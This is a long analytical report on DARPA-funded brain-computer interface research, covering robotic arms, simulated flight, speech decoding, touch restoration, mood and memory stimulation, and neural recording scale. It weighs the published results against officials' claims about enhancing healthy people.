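DARPA's Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme helped pay for Collinger's study, along with the US National Institutes of Health, the Department of Veterans Affairs and a rehabilitation institute in Pittsburgh. The participant was Jan Scheuermann, a 52-year-old woman who could not move her arms or hands because of a degenerative disease. In February 2012 surgeons implanted two arrays of 96 electrodes each in her left motor cortex.

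On the second day of training, she moved the robotic hand freely through three-dimensional space. From the fifth week after surgery, she practised with seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move the arm: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for opening and closing it. The fingers and thumb moved as a single unit.

At first the computer helped by steadying whatever she was not actively moving, but from day 66 she worked without that help. In the last two weeks of the 13-week programme, she hit 91.6 per cent of her targets, compared with 6.2 per cent for random signals. To succeed in a trial, she had to get all seven dimensions right, with ten seconds for each stage of the movement.

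The team also gave Scheuermann nine tasks from the Action Research Arm Test, which therapists use mainly with stroke patients. A patient gets three points for doing a task correctly, two for doing it slowly or imperfectly and one for doing part of it. She scored 15 to 17 out of 27 with the arm and zero without it. A gain of 5.7 points is enough to matter clinically. She could pick up blocks, a ball and narrow tubes, but in the scored sessions she never poured from one glass to another and put the glass back down, even with a paper ball in place of water.

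Scheuermann was slower than Collinger's team suggests when it describes her speed as nearly that of an able-bodied adult. An unimpaired adult takes roughly five seconds over each task. Scheuermann's fastest time was 7.3 seconds, even though she had three attempts and only the best counted, and her average on her quickest day was 9.5. On the last day that she tried stacking three plastic cones, she took 87 seconds in one direction and 126 in the other, with nine drops in all. These were still remarkable results for someone who could not move her own arms.

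Scheuermann said she thought about the goal, such as grabbing the block, rather than how to move each joint. A later paper, *A Brain-Controlled Quadruped Robot*, describes a second study, published in 2015, in which she controlled ten dimensions by adding commands for the shape of the hand. Another volunteer, Nathan Copeland, also felt touch through the arm's sensors, which DARPA described as completing the circuit.

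Later teams have let software control more of the movement. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, a participant used two robotic arms to cut food and feed himself. He supplied four streams of commands, two for each hand, and the software used them to control up to twelve degrees of freedom. This makes the arms far more useful, but the number of moving joints no longer indicates how much the decoder has read from the brain.

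An implant can also control the user's own muscles. Ian Burkhart, who broke his neck diving into the sea, received a 96-electrode array in 2014 in a study by Ohio State University and Battelle, a nonprofit research company. A computer decoded his intended hand movements and activated his forearm through a sleeve of electrodes, letting him grasp and empty a bottle. Battelle's researchers trained the software in several sessions a week for more than a year, during which he thought carefully through each movement. He told MIT Technology Review (*The US military is trying to read minds*, 2019) that how hard he thought determined how much his hand moved, whereas before the accident he had opened it without thinking.

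### What the flight demonstrations measured

Scheuermann also wanted to fly. In 2015 Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told a conference that Scheuermann had flown an F-35 fighter simulator (McGarry, 2015, *This Woman Flew an F-35 Simulator with Her Mind*). She had no flying experience. Prabhakar said Scheuermann thought about controlling the aircraft directly, whereas a pilot would think about moving a joystick.

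*Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface* (Kryger, Wester and colleagues, 2017) describes six sessions in which a volunteer with the same kind of implant flew simulated jets and a propeller plane. The researchers varied the aircraft, the view, the method of control, the gains (how strongly the plane responded to a decoded command) and the limits on that response to find the combination that worked best. By the end, she could perform the manoeuvres they asked for, hold a flight path and avoid dives, spins and crashes, which were their qualitative criteria for success. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and suggested that it might offer disabled people a new form of recreation.

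A decoder built for an arm could also steer a simulated plane, but the study did not measure whether its user flew faster or more accurately than someone with a joystick. According to Sanchez and Miranda, Scheuermann looked at the plane on a monitor and imagined it turning. She described raising and lowering its nose and banking it left and right. Those are two streams of commands, fewer than she used for the arm. The simulator handled the rest of the flight, and the researchers' limits on the controls would have made violent mistakes less likely. A fighter pilot also has to manage speed, sensors, weapons and other aircraft.

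DARPA then moved from one aircraft to three. Between June 2016 and January 2017, Copeland steered a simulated lead drone and kept two more in formation with it, a DARPA spokesman told Warrior Maven, a defence news site. Justin Sanchez announced the result in September 2018, describing it as control of "three simultaneous types of aircraft". Defense One (2018) began its report by saying that "a person with a brain chip can now pilot a swarm of drones", although Copeland had steered only simulated ones.

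The spokesman did not make clear whether Copeland adjusted each of the two followers himself or software held them in place behind the leader. If software did, he was steering only one aircraft, and the other two would have followed it in the same way had he used a joystick. Either way, the demonstration sent signals from the aircraft back to the operator, which Scheuermann's flight had not done.

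A more recent flying experiment measured performance properly. Researchers decoded the movements that a man with paralysis tried to make with three groups of fingers, which let him fly a virtual four-rotor drone through an obstacle course of rings. The University of Michigan's *Unprecedented level of control allows person without use of limbs to operate* (2025) reports that he flew about six times better than users of scalp electrodes had. In a separate test of the finger decoder, he reached 76 targets a minute. These are strong results compared with a nonsurgical BCI, but a commander choosing between an implant and a hand controller would need a comparison of those two.

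Al Emondi told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that DARPA's nonsurgical devices were really for working with drone swarms "at the speed of thought rather than through mechanical devices". None of the flights tested whether thought was faster than mechanical controls. Decoding also takes time, and the 450-millisecond smoothing window in Scheuermann's robotic arm was longer than a healthy person's reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

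### From attempted speech to words

Speech decoders also read commands to muscles, specifically those that move the lips, jaw, tongue and voice box, so the person has to try to speak. The Davis system, the best documented of the recent decoders, works in three steps.

The system records from 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur, which gives 512 numbers in total.

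A neural network then estimates, every 80 milliseconds, which speech sound the man is attempting. It assigns a probability to each of the 39 phonemes (basic sounds) of American English, to silence and to a "blank" that means no new sound. The blank is useful because nobody can mark exactly when a man who cannot speak clearly began each sound. During training, the method merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so K, K, blank, A, T, T becomes "cat". The researchers therefore need to know only which sentence he was attempting.

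Finally, a language model turns the sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It combines the evidence from the brain with how likely each word is in context. Suppose that, after "turn on the", the network gives the sounds of "hair" a probability of 0.5 and those of "air" 0.3. If the language model gives "hair" a probability of 0.001 in that position and "air" 0.05, the products are 0.0005 and 0.015. The system then chooses "air", whose product is 30 times as large, even though "hair" was the better match for the brain signal.

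Words appear on the screen while the man is still speaking. When he stops, the computer decodes the whole sentence again, and a large language model ranks the candidate sentences. This takes a median of 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it running the language models, and about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. A synthetic version of his old voice can then read the result aloud.

These systems work in large part because of the language model, which also affects the kind of mistakes they make. One sentence that the man marked as wrong included the phrase "premium waters for the anna doll". Every word is real English, so a listener may not notice that the speaker meant something else. The man marked a sentence as correct only if it matched what he had tried to say, down to the plurals.

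### Speech trials since 2021

In 2021 Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) became the first to decode words from the brain activity of someone whose vocal tract was paralysed, as they reported in *Neuroprosthesis for decoding speech in a paralyzed person with anarthria*. Their system could decode only 50 words. The UCSF researchers then tried spelling, in which the user silently tried to say a code word for each letter. Scimex's *Device that decodes brain activity to spell sentences could help patients speak* reports that this method also worked with a vocabulary of more than 9,000 words, at an average error rate of 8.23 per cent.

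Two trials in 2023 decoded speech much faster than earlier systems had. Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, used electrodes on the surface of the brain to produce text, a synthetic voice and the facial movements of an on-screen avatar. Willett and colleagues at Stanford used penetrating electrodes and a far larger vocabulary in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. With a small vocabulary, their system made 2.7 times fewer word errors than the previous best, according to Scimex's *New records in brain-computer interfaces set*. Both systems still got about one word in four wrong in their main large-vocabulary tests.

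Card and colleagues have largely solved that problem for one person. When the Davis participant read out sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. When he tried to speak aloud, he reached about 31 words a minute with over 99 per cent accuracy. Mouthing the words silently tired him less and raised his speed to almost 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. The team used various versions of the decoder for both measurements over the course of the study.

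| Trial | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Errors | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues, UCSF, 2021 | 15 | 50 | 26% of words | Facebook and others |
| UCSF spelling system, 2022 | About 6 (29.4 characters) | 1,152 | 6% of characters | NIH and others |
| Willett and colleagues, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 125,000 | 24% of words | NIH, Veterans Affairs, private donors |
| Metzger and colleagues, UCSF, 2023 | 78 | 1,024 | 25% of words | NIH and non-government sources |
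| Card and colleagues, Davis, 2026, silent copying | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% of words | See below |
| Card and colleagues, Davis, 2026, home use | 56 | 125,000 | 8% of sentences rated incorrect | See below |

DARPA is not among the main funders of any of these trials. The Pentagon's health affairs office, which is separate from DARPA, was the lead funder in 2024 of earlier work with the Davis participant. Marcure, writing for the University of California, credits the National Science Foundation and NIH with supporting the research on the participant's cursor. Codon credits DARPA's programmes with enabling speech decoders, and they did pay for much of the earlier research on reading the motor cortex. However, medical agencies and private money funded the later work on speech.

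The home results matter more than the laboratory records. Over nearly two years, the Davis participant used the system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and communicated almost two million words. He kept a full-time job, whereas DARPA's arm never became part of anyone's working life in this way. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect him, and he could then use the system for up to 19 hours.

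Free conversation was harder than copying. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as correct at once, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and called 26 per cent mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. These results come from one person, and the system is still awkward, with cables running from two sockets fixed to his skull to a cart of computers too bulky to take out of the house.

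In 2025, Wairagkar and colleagues, also at Davis, aimed to remove the delay by turning brain signals straight into sound, in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* notes that this kind of system can carry the tone, speed and volume of speech, which text discards. The drawback is that no language model can correct a word before the listener hears it.

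In September 2026, an NIH-funded team at UCSF added gestures to speech decoding. The team recorded from three people with paralysis of the body and vocal tract, using one sheet of electrodes on the surface of each person's brain. Two of them then controlled a full-body avatar that could talk while waving or giving a thumbs-up. According to NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026), running two existing decoders side by side was not enough because brain activity during combined speech and gesture differed from the sum of the activity for each alone. Decoders worked better on combined expressions when the team trained them on people doing both at once.

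One participant reached a median accuracy of 100 per cent for both speech and gesture across three blocks of conversation, according to *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势* (2026), a report from China's national radio (央广网). Participants chose from a limited set of phrases and gestures, so the score is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers say they need to test more people and larger sets before anyone could use the system in practice.

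### Implanted users and able-bodied people

People speak at about 160 words a minute in conversation and type at about 36 on a smartphone, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The fastest implant users therefore communicate faster than people type on a phone. The Davis participant's 56 words a minute is about a third of conversational speed. The 78 in Metzger's study is about half, but fewer than 60 of those words are correct.

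None of these trials shows an implanted user outperforming an able-bodied person at the same task. The closest comparison is with phone typing, but the phone typists were different people writing different text, and an able-bodied person in a hurry could dictate instead. For people with paralysis, the relevant comparison is with what they could do before the implant. The Davis participant had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to interpret his speech, so the implant made him about eight times faster.

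Even he sometimes did better with an eye tracker than with the implant. His neural cursor was better for selecting small squares on a screen, but the eye tracker was better for large ones. In daily use he typically controlled the BCI's own menus with his eyes and used the neural cursor for his computer. An eye tracker needs no surgery, and healthy people can use one too.

A more basic obstacle to using these decoders for enhancement is that they read the commands that would normally go to the mouth or hand, which a healthy person's muscles already carry out quickly and with few mistakes. To be worth an operation, a speech implant would have to let people compose and attempt words faster than they can say them. The Davis participant sped up from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sound. But ALS had made voicing exhausting for him, so his gain is weak evidence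 that a healthy speaker would also speed up.

An implant might still help someone whose hands and voice are already busy, which was one of the uses Vidal proposed for pilots in the 1970s. The UCSF result shows that one implant can carry two streams of commands at once, although most people can talk and gesture together without a device. Researchers could test the idea by having a healthy pilot fly by hand while sending other commands through a BCI, and checking whether the flying got worse. It might well, since Burkhart found that thinking about a movement took effort even when he wasn't also flying an aircraft.

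## Stimulating the brain to restore touch, mood and memory

A BCI can decode movement or speech just by recording brain activity. To restore a lost sense, lift someone's mood or strengthen a memory, it also has to stimulate the brain, usually by passing small electric currents through implanted electrodes. DARPA has funded research on all three. The memory research is the most relevant to keeping up with AI, because better memory is one of the main benefits supporters of enhancement hope to offer healthy people.

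### What a pulse does to nearby neurons

A resting neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. A brief negative pulse from an electrode changes that voltage in nearby neurons, and if the change is large enough, a neuron fires as it would in response to signals from other neurons. The electrode then immediately delivers a positive pulse, because charge left behind can damage the tissue.

Axons, the long fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others, respond to weaker currents than cell bodies do. An electrode therefore activates axons that run past it, including some from neurons centimetres away. Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023) report in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* that pulses in white matter, where axons run in bundles, spread activity to distant regions, while pulses in grey matter, which holds most of the cell bodies,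 have more local effects.

Stimulating neurons is less precise than recording from them. When an electrode records from several neurons, they can often be distinguished by the shapes of their spikes, and a decoder can ignore those that carry nothing useful. Stimulation through the same electrode activates both excitatory and inhibitory cells and makes them fire together in time with the pulses, which they do not normally do. Mistakes in stimulation are also harder to correct, because a patient can see a cursor's errors on the screen but cannot see that an implant has strengthened the wrong memory.

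Too much current can set off abnormal bursts of activity that may lead to a seizure. Before each session, Ezzyat's team raised the current in steps of 0.5 milliamps while a neurologist watched for such bursts. The team never went above 1.5 milliamps for electrodes deep in the brain or 3.5 for those on its surface.

### Touch through a robotic hand

Restoring touch has produced the clearest improvement in what a patient can do. Nathan Copeland has electrodes in both his motor cortex and the part of the cortex that handles touch. When sensors in the robotic hand detected force on a finger, a computer used the electrodes in the touch area to stimulate his brain, and he felt pressure in his own paralysed hand.

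Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported in 2021 that this halved his median time on tasks from a clinical arm test, from 20.9 seconds without touch to 10.2 seconds with it. He could see the arm in both conditions, and most of the time he saved was in grasping objects, where it is hard to see whether the fingers have a firm hold. The study had only one participant, but the comparison is good because he used the same arm with and without the stimulation.

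DARPA's HAPTIX programme (Hand Proprioception and Touch Interfaces) gave amputees a sense of touch through electrodes in the arm, placed in what remained of the nerves that once served the missing hand. At the University of Utah, participant Keven Walgamott used a motorised hand with this kind of feedback to pick up an egg without cracking it and to pluck grapes without crushing them. Because the electrodes are not in the brain, HAPTIX devices are neural interfaces but not BCIs, and they avoid the risks of brain surgery.

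Both projects restored a sense that healthy people already have. Geoff Ling, who ran DARPA's prosthetics work, has imagined adding a new one. He told Defense One that someone with a third eye for ultraviolet light would use it in everything they did. But a camera and a screen can already make ultraviolet visible to ordinary eyes, so an implant would have to work much better than a display to be worthwhile.

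### SUBNETS and mood

SUBNETS, DARPA's psychiatric programme, set out to build implants that would record the brain and stimulate it when a patient needed help. In 2018, Vikram Rao and colleagues at UCSF published a study of 25 people with epilepsy, whose symptoms of depression ranged from minimal to severe. Stimulating the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, improved mood in those with moderate to severe symptoms. Codon overstates this result when it lists relief of "severe depression" in 25 people with epilepsy among the agency's successes. Rao's team compared the stimulation with sham stimulation and with stimulation of other brain sites, which makes a placebo effect less likely. But they measured mood in hospital around the time of the stimulation, so they found a short-term improvement and did not test whether it would treat depression.

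Rao's team also chose when to switch on the current, so this was not a closed loop. Members of the same group tried one in 2021 with a woman whose depression had resisted other treatments. When the implant detected a pattern of activity linked to her symptoms in one region of her brain, it stimulated another. She improved quickly and stayed better, but a single case without a comparison group cannot show how much the device helped.

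Deep brain stimulation for depression has remained largely experimental, according to the review *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*. The review also describes a closed-loop implant that doctors already use for epilepsy, which detects abnormal activity and stimulates the brain to stop the seizure. In a long-term study, the implant reduced seizures by about 44 per cent after one year and by a median of around 75 per cent by the ninth. Epilepsy is an easier target because seizures have an obvious electrical signature and doctors can count them, whereas they assess depression mostly by asking the patient.

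### Predicting one part of the hippocampus from another

DARPA's memory programmes, REMIND and then RAM, supported two very different methods. In one, Ted Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest tried to reproduce the firing patterns the brain uses to form a memory.

The researchers worked on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that is essential for forming new memories. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to a neighbouring region, CA1. The researchers recorded both while a person or animal did a memory task, and built a model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's. If CA1 failed to produce a good firing pattern, electrodes could supply the one the model predicted.

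For each CA1 neuron, the model adds up three quantities:

w = u + a + ε

Here u is the combined effect of recent spikes in CA3, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own last spike, and ε is random noise. The model predicts a spike whenever w reaches a threshold. It is nonlinear because u depends on combinations of spikes as well as on each one separately. Suppose the threshold is 1 and one spike from a CA3 neuron adds 0.4. Two spikes would add 0.8, which is below the threshold. If the recordings show that two spikes close together have an extra effect of 0.3, the total becomes 1.1 and the model predicts that the CA1 neuron will fire.

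The first tests were in rats. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field, describes animals in which researchers had chemically damaged the connection between CA3 and CA1. The rats had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed, then press the other. They succeeded on more than 90 per cent of trials with the device and on fewer than 50 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing.

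Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported the first human results in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes it as a DARPA-funded pilot study. The eight participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus. Each saw an image on a touch screen and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from a group. Later, they rated how familiar various images looked, including some they had never seen. The computer stimulated CA1 only while a participant was first looking at an image.

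In the paper, stimulation based on the model improved performance by 37 per cent during the picture-matching task and by 35 per cent in the analysis that included the later test. Codon gives the result as 36 per cent in one place and 37 in another. As a control, the team used random patterns of stimulation on some trials. These left performance unchanged or made it worse, so the benefit came from the pattern and not simply from the current.

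These percentages are relative to performance without stimulation, so they sound larger than the change in the share of correct answers. In a later study, for instance, four people with no history of head injury went from 66.0 to 89.7 per cent correct, a gain of about 24 percentage points, or 36 per cent in relative terms.

### Who benefited in the follow-ups

The later study, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), covered 25 patients from the same pool and added a second kind of stimulation. The researchers sorted the pictures into categories such as animals and tools, then looked for firing patterns that went with each category in each patient's brain. They could then play back the "animal" pattern when an animal appeared. On a third of trials the patient received the right pattern, on another third a random pattern or one for the wrong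 category, and on the rest no stimulation. The memory test began at least 15 minutes after the session ended.

Among the 12 patients with impaired memory, the right pattern raised scores from 61.9 to 75.5 per cent, a relative gain of 22.0 per cent. Among the 12 with normal memory, scores rose from 76.1 to 83.0 per cent, a relative gain of 9.1 per cent. The wrong patterns reduced the impaired group's score to 56.4 per cent and made almost no difference to the group with normal memory.

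The researchers excluded buildings, one of the five picture categories, from these results because category-based stimulation had consistently made memory for buildings worse. They had a reason, since the category mixed houses with bridges and sports arenas and may not have matched anything coherent in the brain. But dropping the worst-performing category after seeing the results makes the average benefit look larger.

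The category method did less well when the same laboratories examined it on its own. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic ... of stimulus features and categories*, tested 14 patients. Overall, three remembered significantly more with the matching patterns and four remembered significantly less. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in nine and worsened in five.

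Nearly all of the improvement was in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six patients improved in at least one category. None of the four people with intact memory who received the same stimulation improved in any category.

These findings are tentative because each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the matching stimulation. The researchers estimated the statistical power of each comparison at about 10 per cent, so they would miss a real effect of the expected size about nine times out of ten. The lack of improvement in people with intact memory is therefore weak evidence that the method cannot help them. Twelve of the 14 patients also share identification codes with patients in the 2022 study, so the two papers are not independent. One of them, a 31-year-old woman, is listed with normal memory in the 2022 study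 and mild impairment in the later one.

### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania looked for moments when the brain was in a poor state to learn and tried to shift it into a better one. The group did not try to reproduce the pattern of any particular memory.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, worked with 25 epilepsy patients. In at least three sessions without stimulation, the patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic to clear their minds, and recalled as many words as they could. The team used these sessions to train a classifier, a program that estimated from the brain recordings whether the patient would later remember each word:

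p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the strength of the signal at one electrode in one frequency band. The weights w and the constant b come from the training sessions, and p is the estimated probability of recall. In a later session, if p fell below 0.5 while the patient was studying a word, the system stimulated the brain for half a second. For comparison, patients studied some lists without stimulation.

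The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one word that a patient went on to remember and one that they forgot, it ranked them correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even so, when the team stimulated the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, patients were 15 per cent more likely to recall a stimulated word than a comparable word on the other lists. They normally recalled about 26 per cent of the words, so this is roughly one extra word for every 25 stimulated. Stimulating other regions brought no benefit.

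Timing seems to matter because stimulation can also do harm. Kahana told Remaly, a medical reporter, that earlier work had shown stimulation during periods of good function "was likely to make memory worse". *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, by Jacobs, Miller and colleagues, is one such study. The Wake Forest team also stimulated the hippocampus, but suggests that it avoided this problem by using at most 20 pulses a second on each channel, far fewer than in the studies that found harm.

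A labelling error later allowed the Pennsylvania group to test whether the timing of stimulation mattered. In Ezzyat and Kragel's 2023 study of 47 patients, the error scrambled the training data for 13 of them, so their classifiers triggered stimulation at effectively random moments. Recall rose by 10.4 per cent with properly timed stimulation and fell by 3.4 per cent with random timing, although that fall could easily have been chance. The direct comparison between the groups was less conclusive, because a gap at least as large would appear about 8 times in 100 even if timing made no difference.

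Electrode position made a bigger difference. Properly timed stimulation close to white matter improved recall by 28.3 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent at sites further away. This fits the idea that axons carry the effect to the rest of the memory network. It also means the average improvement depends heavily on where surgeons happened to place the electrodes.

Moser's *AI-guided Brain Stimulation Aids Memory in Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that the group also improved word recall by 19 per cent among patients with brain injuries, the people RAM was meant to help. The most recent analysis, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues' *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026), covers 50 patients. It found a 12.4 per cent improvement with closed-loop stimulation and no reliable change with random timing.

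The table sets the main human studies side by side. The percentages are relative to performance without stimulation.

| Study | Patients | Memory test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampson and colleagues, 2018 | 8 | Images, after short and longer delays | No stimulation; random patterns | +37% in the task, +35% with the later test |
| Roeder and colleagues, 2022 | 25 | Images, at least 15 minutes after the session | No stimulation; random or wrong patterns | +22.0% with impaired memory, +9.1% with normal memory |
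| Roeder and colleagues, 2024 | 14 | Images, by category | No stimulation; wrong patterns | 3 patients better overall, 4 worse |
| Ezzyat and colleagues, 2018 | 25 | Lists of 12 words | No stimulation; other brain regions | +15% for stimulated words |
| Ezzyat and colleagues, 2023 | 47 | Lists of 12 words | No stimulation; random timing | +10.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | Word lists | No stimulation; random timing | +12.4% |

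The rows add up to 169 patients, but some are counted more than once. Besides the overlap between the two Roeder studies, 14 of the 47 patients in the 2023 study had appeared in an earlier paper.

### From patients to healthy people

Justin Sanchez, who led DARPA's biological technologies office, asked Defense One to imagine giving memory "a boost by 20, 30, 40 percent", which he presented as an alternative form of education. The gains in the table are about that size or slightly smaller, but they do not show that a healthy person would get the same benefit.

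All the patients had epilepsy severe enough to need electrodes in the brain, and many had damage in the regions that store memories. They took the tests in hospital within days or weeks of surgery, and the Wake Forest team chose test days when patients would be on at least a partial dose of their anti-seizure drugs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from offsetting deficits caused by illness and medication, which a healthy person would not have.

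In Zhang's analysis, closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 21.5 per cent among patients who normally remembered less than about 30 per cent of the words. Among those who remembered more, the gain was 2.8 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. Chance may also explain part of the difference between the groups, because patients who happen to do badly on the unstimulated lists will tend to do better on the others. But patients who received randomly timed stimulation showed no such pattern, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

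The best evidence for enhancement comes from six people in the 2022 Roeder study who had no history of head injury and no memory problem on standard tests. Their scores rose from 68.6 to 79.2 per cent with the right stimulation patterns, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and all six had epilepsy. Four others who had recovered normal memory after a serious head injury did not improve.

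The tests were also narrow. The Wake Forest team measured recognition of pictures for up to about 75 minutes and found only preliminary signs of an effect after a day. The Pennsylvania patients recalled each list within a minute or so of studying it. Neither group tested whether stimulation helps someone learn a language, understand a briefing or use a fact weeks later. A healthy person can write down a list of 12 words, so an implant would have to help with something harder to justify surgery.

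The case for continuing is much stronger for people with memory loss. Kahana's group has formed a company, Nia Therapeutics, to develop a treatment, and Kahana and Rizzuto introduce a new stimulator for it in *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*. But the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current approaches to memory "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not yet fully understand how human memory works.

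### What passed between the rats

DARPA officials made much larger claims for an experiment in rats, which Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) describe in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*. The experiment used the lever task from the earlier implant studies. A rat pressed whichever lever appeared, waited, poked its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall, and then had to press the other lever to earn a drop of water. The longer the wait, the more often rats forgot which lever they had pressed.

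Six trained "donor" rats could do the task with long waits. Five "recipients" had learned the same steps, including the rule of choosing the opposite lever, but had never waited more than about three seconds. The researchers put a donor and a recipient in separate chambers and gave both the same lever at the same time. When the model detected a strong memory pattern in the donor's hippocampus, a computer delivered that pattern to the recipient's hippocampus. The recipient then faced a wait of 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

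The recipients chose correctly more often with the donor's pattern than without it, though less often than fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns did not help, and neither did the right pattern delivered three seconds late. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from the current making the rats more alert.

At a DARPA event in 2015, Geoff Ling said that the researchers had given the signals to "an animal that was stupid" and that it could then do the full task. He said this cut the learning time from eight weeks to seconds. Sanchez told Defense One that researchers "could inject memory using the precise neural codes for certain skills", and thought the same might be possible between people.

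The experiment does not support this. The recipients already knew how to do the task, and on each trial they received only one bit of information, whether the lever had been on the left or the right. They did worse on trials without stimulation in the same sessions, so they had not acquired the donor's ability to cope with long waits. The paper speculates that a future device might supply information "without prior training", but Roeder and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote in 2022 that such transfer had worked only "in a limited manner".

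Doug Weber, the former DARPA programme manager who had pointed to the damage implanted electrodes cause, doubted that anyone could build the device Sanchez had in mind, even with perfect electrodes. He said that a computer moves information from one component to the next in an orderly way, but that information in the brain is "so widely distributed" that this degree of integration is far out of reach.

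The human studies also give reason for doubt. In the 2024 Roeder experiment, the researchers had to derive a separate "animal" or "tool" pattern for every patient, and the patterns worked unreliably even in the patient's own brain. Patterns for the wrong category improved memory in seven of the 67 combinations, compared with nine for the right category. Someone else's pattern for flying an aircraft would be far more complicated, and nobody has identified one to copy.

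### Nerve stimulation and learning in healthy volunteers

Weber thought helping people learn was more realistic than giving them finished memories. He set up Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT) to test this by stimulating the vagus nerve, which runs between the brain and organs including the heart, lungs and gut. Animal experiments had suggested that a pulse to this nerve at the right moment makes the brain change more readily in response to what it is learning. Teams at seven universities studied marksmanship, surveillance and language.

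In one of the language studies, published by Fernando Llanos and colleagues in 2020, English speakers learned to tell apart the four tones of Mandarin. A syllable's meaning can change depending on whether its pitch stays level, rises, dips or falls. The researchers stimulated a branch of the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear, too weakly for the volunteers to feel. One group received the pulses with the two tones that English speakers find easier, another with the two harder tones, and a third received no pulses.

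Stimulation helped people learn the easier tones, including in recordings they had not heard before, but it did not help with the harder ones. The original reason for pairing pulses with a stimulus was to change the brain's response to it, yet brain recordings before and after the training showed no change in how the brain represented the sounds. The researchers suggested that the pulses helped people notice and remember differences that were already fairly clear to them.

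Unlike the memory implant studies, this one tested healthy people and needed no surgery. But the groups were small and the task lasted a single session, so the results are weak evidence on whether stimulation would shorten a language course. The volunteers also had to do all the usual training. The one-bit transfer between rats is still the closest this research has come to downloading a skill.

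## Recording from many more neurons

The man at Davis speaks through 256 electrodes, and Jan Scheuermann moved her robotic arm with 192. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so both implants sampled a tiny part of its activity. DARPA and several companies have tried to raise the number of channels, expecting a larger sample to let a computer read much more. Extra channels improve decoding, but each addition tends to help less than the one before.

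### Why more channels help, and why the gains shrink

A decoder benefits from extra neurons because their random errors partly cancel. Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, simulated neurons whose firing combined three things: the signal the decoder wanted, noise private to each neuron, and noise that all the neurons shared. If a is the size of the private noise and c the size of the shared noise, averaging N equally good neurons leaves:

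noise = √(a²/N + c²)

Suppose a is 10 and c is 1. One neuron has a noise level of about 10, and averaging 100 neurons brings it down to 1.4. Averaging 10,000 only brings it down to 1.0, because the shared noise does not average out. A decoder can remove some of the shared noise in other ways. Lebedev suggests recording from several brain areas, whose noise is less alike, or including neurons that carry the noise but little of the signal, so that the decoder can subtract the noise.

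Several studies had found that decoding accuracy levels off at about 50 neurons, and one paper concluded that large recordings could not improve BCIs. Lebedev argued that the method could be causing this plateau. Researchers usually draw random groups from the neurons they have recorded and compare large groups with small ones. If they have recorded only 50 neurons, any two different groups of 49 share 48 members, so their scores must converge. When he drew groups from 5,000 simulated neurons, accuracy kept rising well past 50.

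However, the best 30 to 50 neurons in his simulation did practically as well as the whole population. A larger recording helped mostly because it was more likely to include good neurons. It would also help a decoder that has to read several things at once, since the best neurons for hand position may not be the best for grip.

Activity in the real brain is also repetitive. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes a monkey experiment in which a decoder predicted the animal's choices from a single combined pattern of activity almost as well as from the full recording. It also reports that choice signals in mice are sparse and spread across many regions. An implant may therefore gain more from reaching new areas than from adding electrodes to one already covered.

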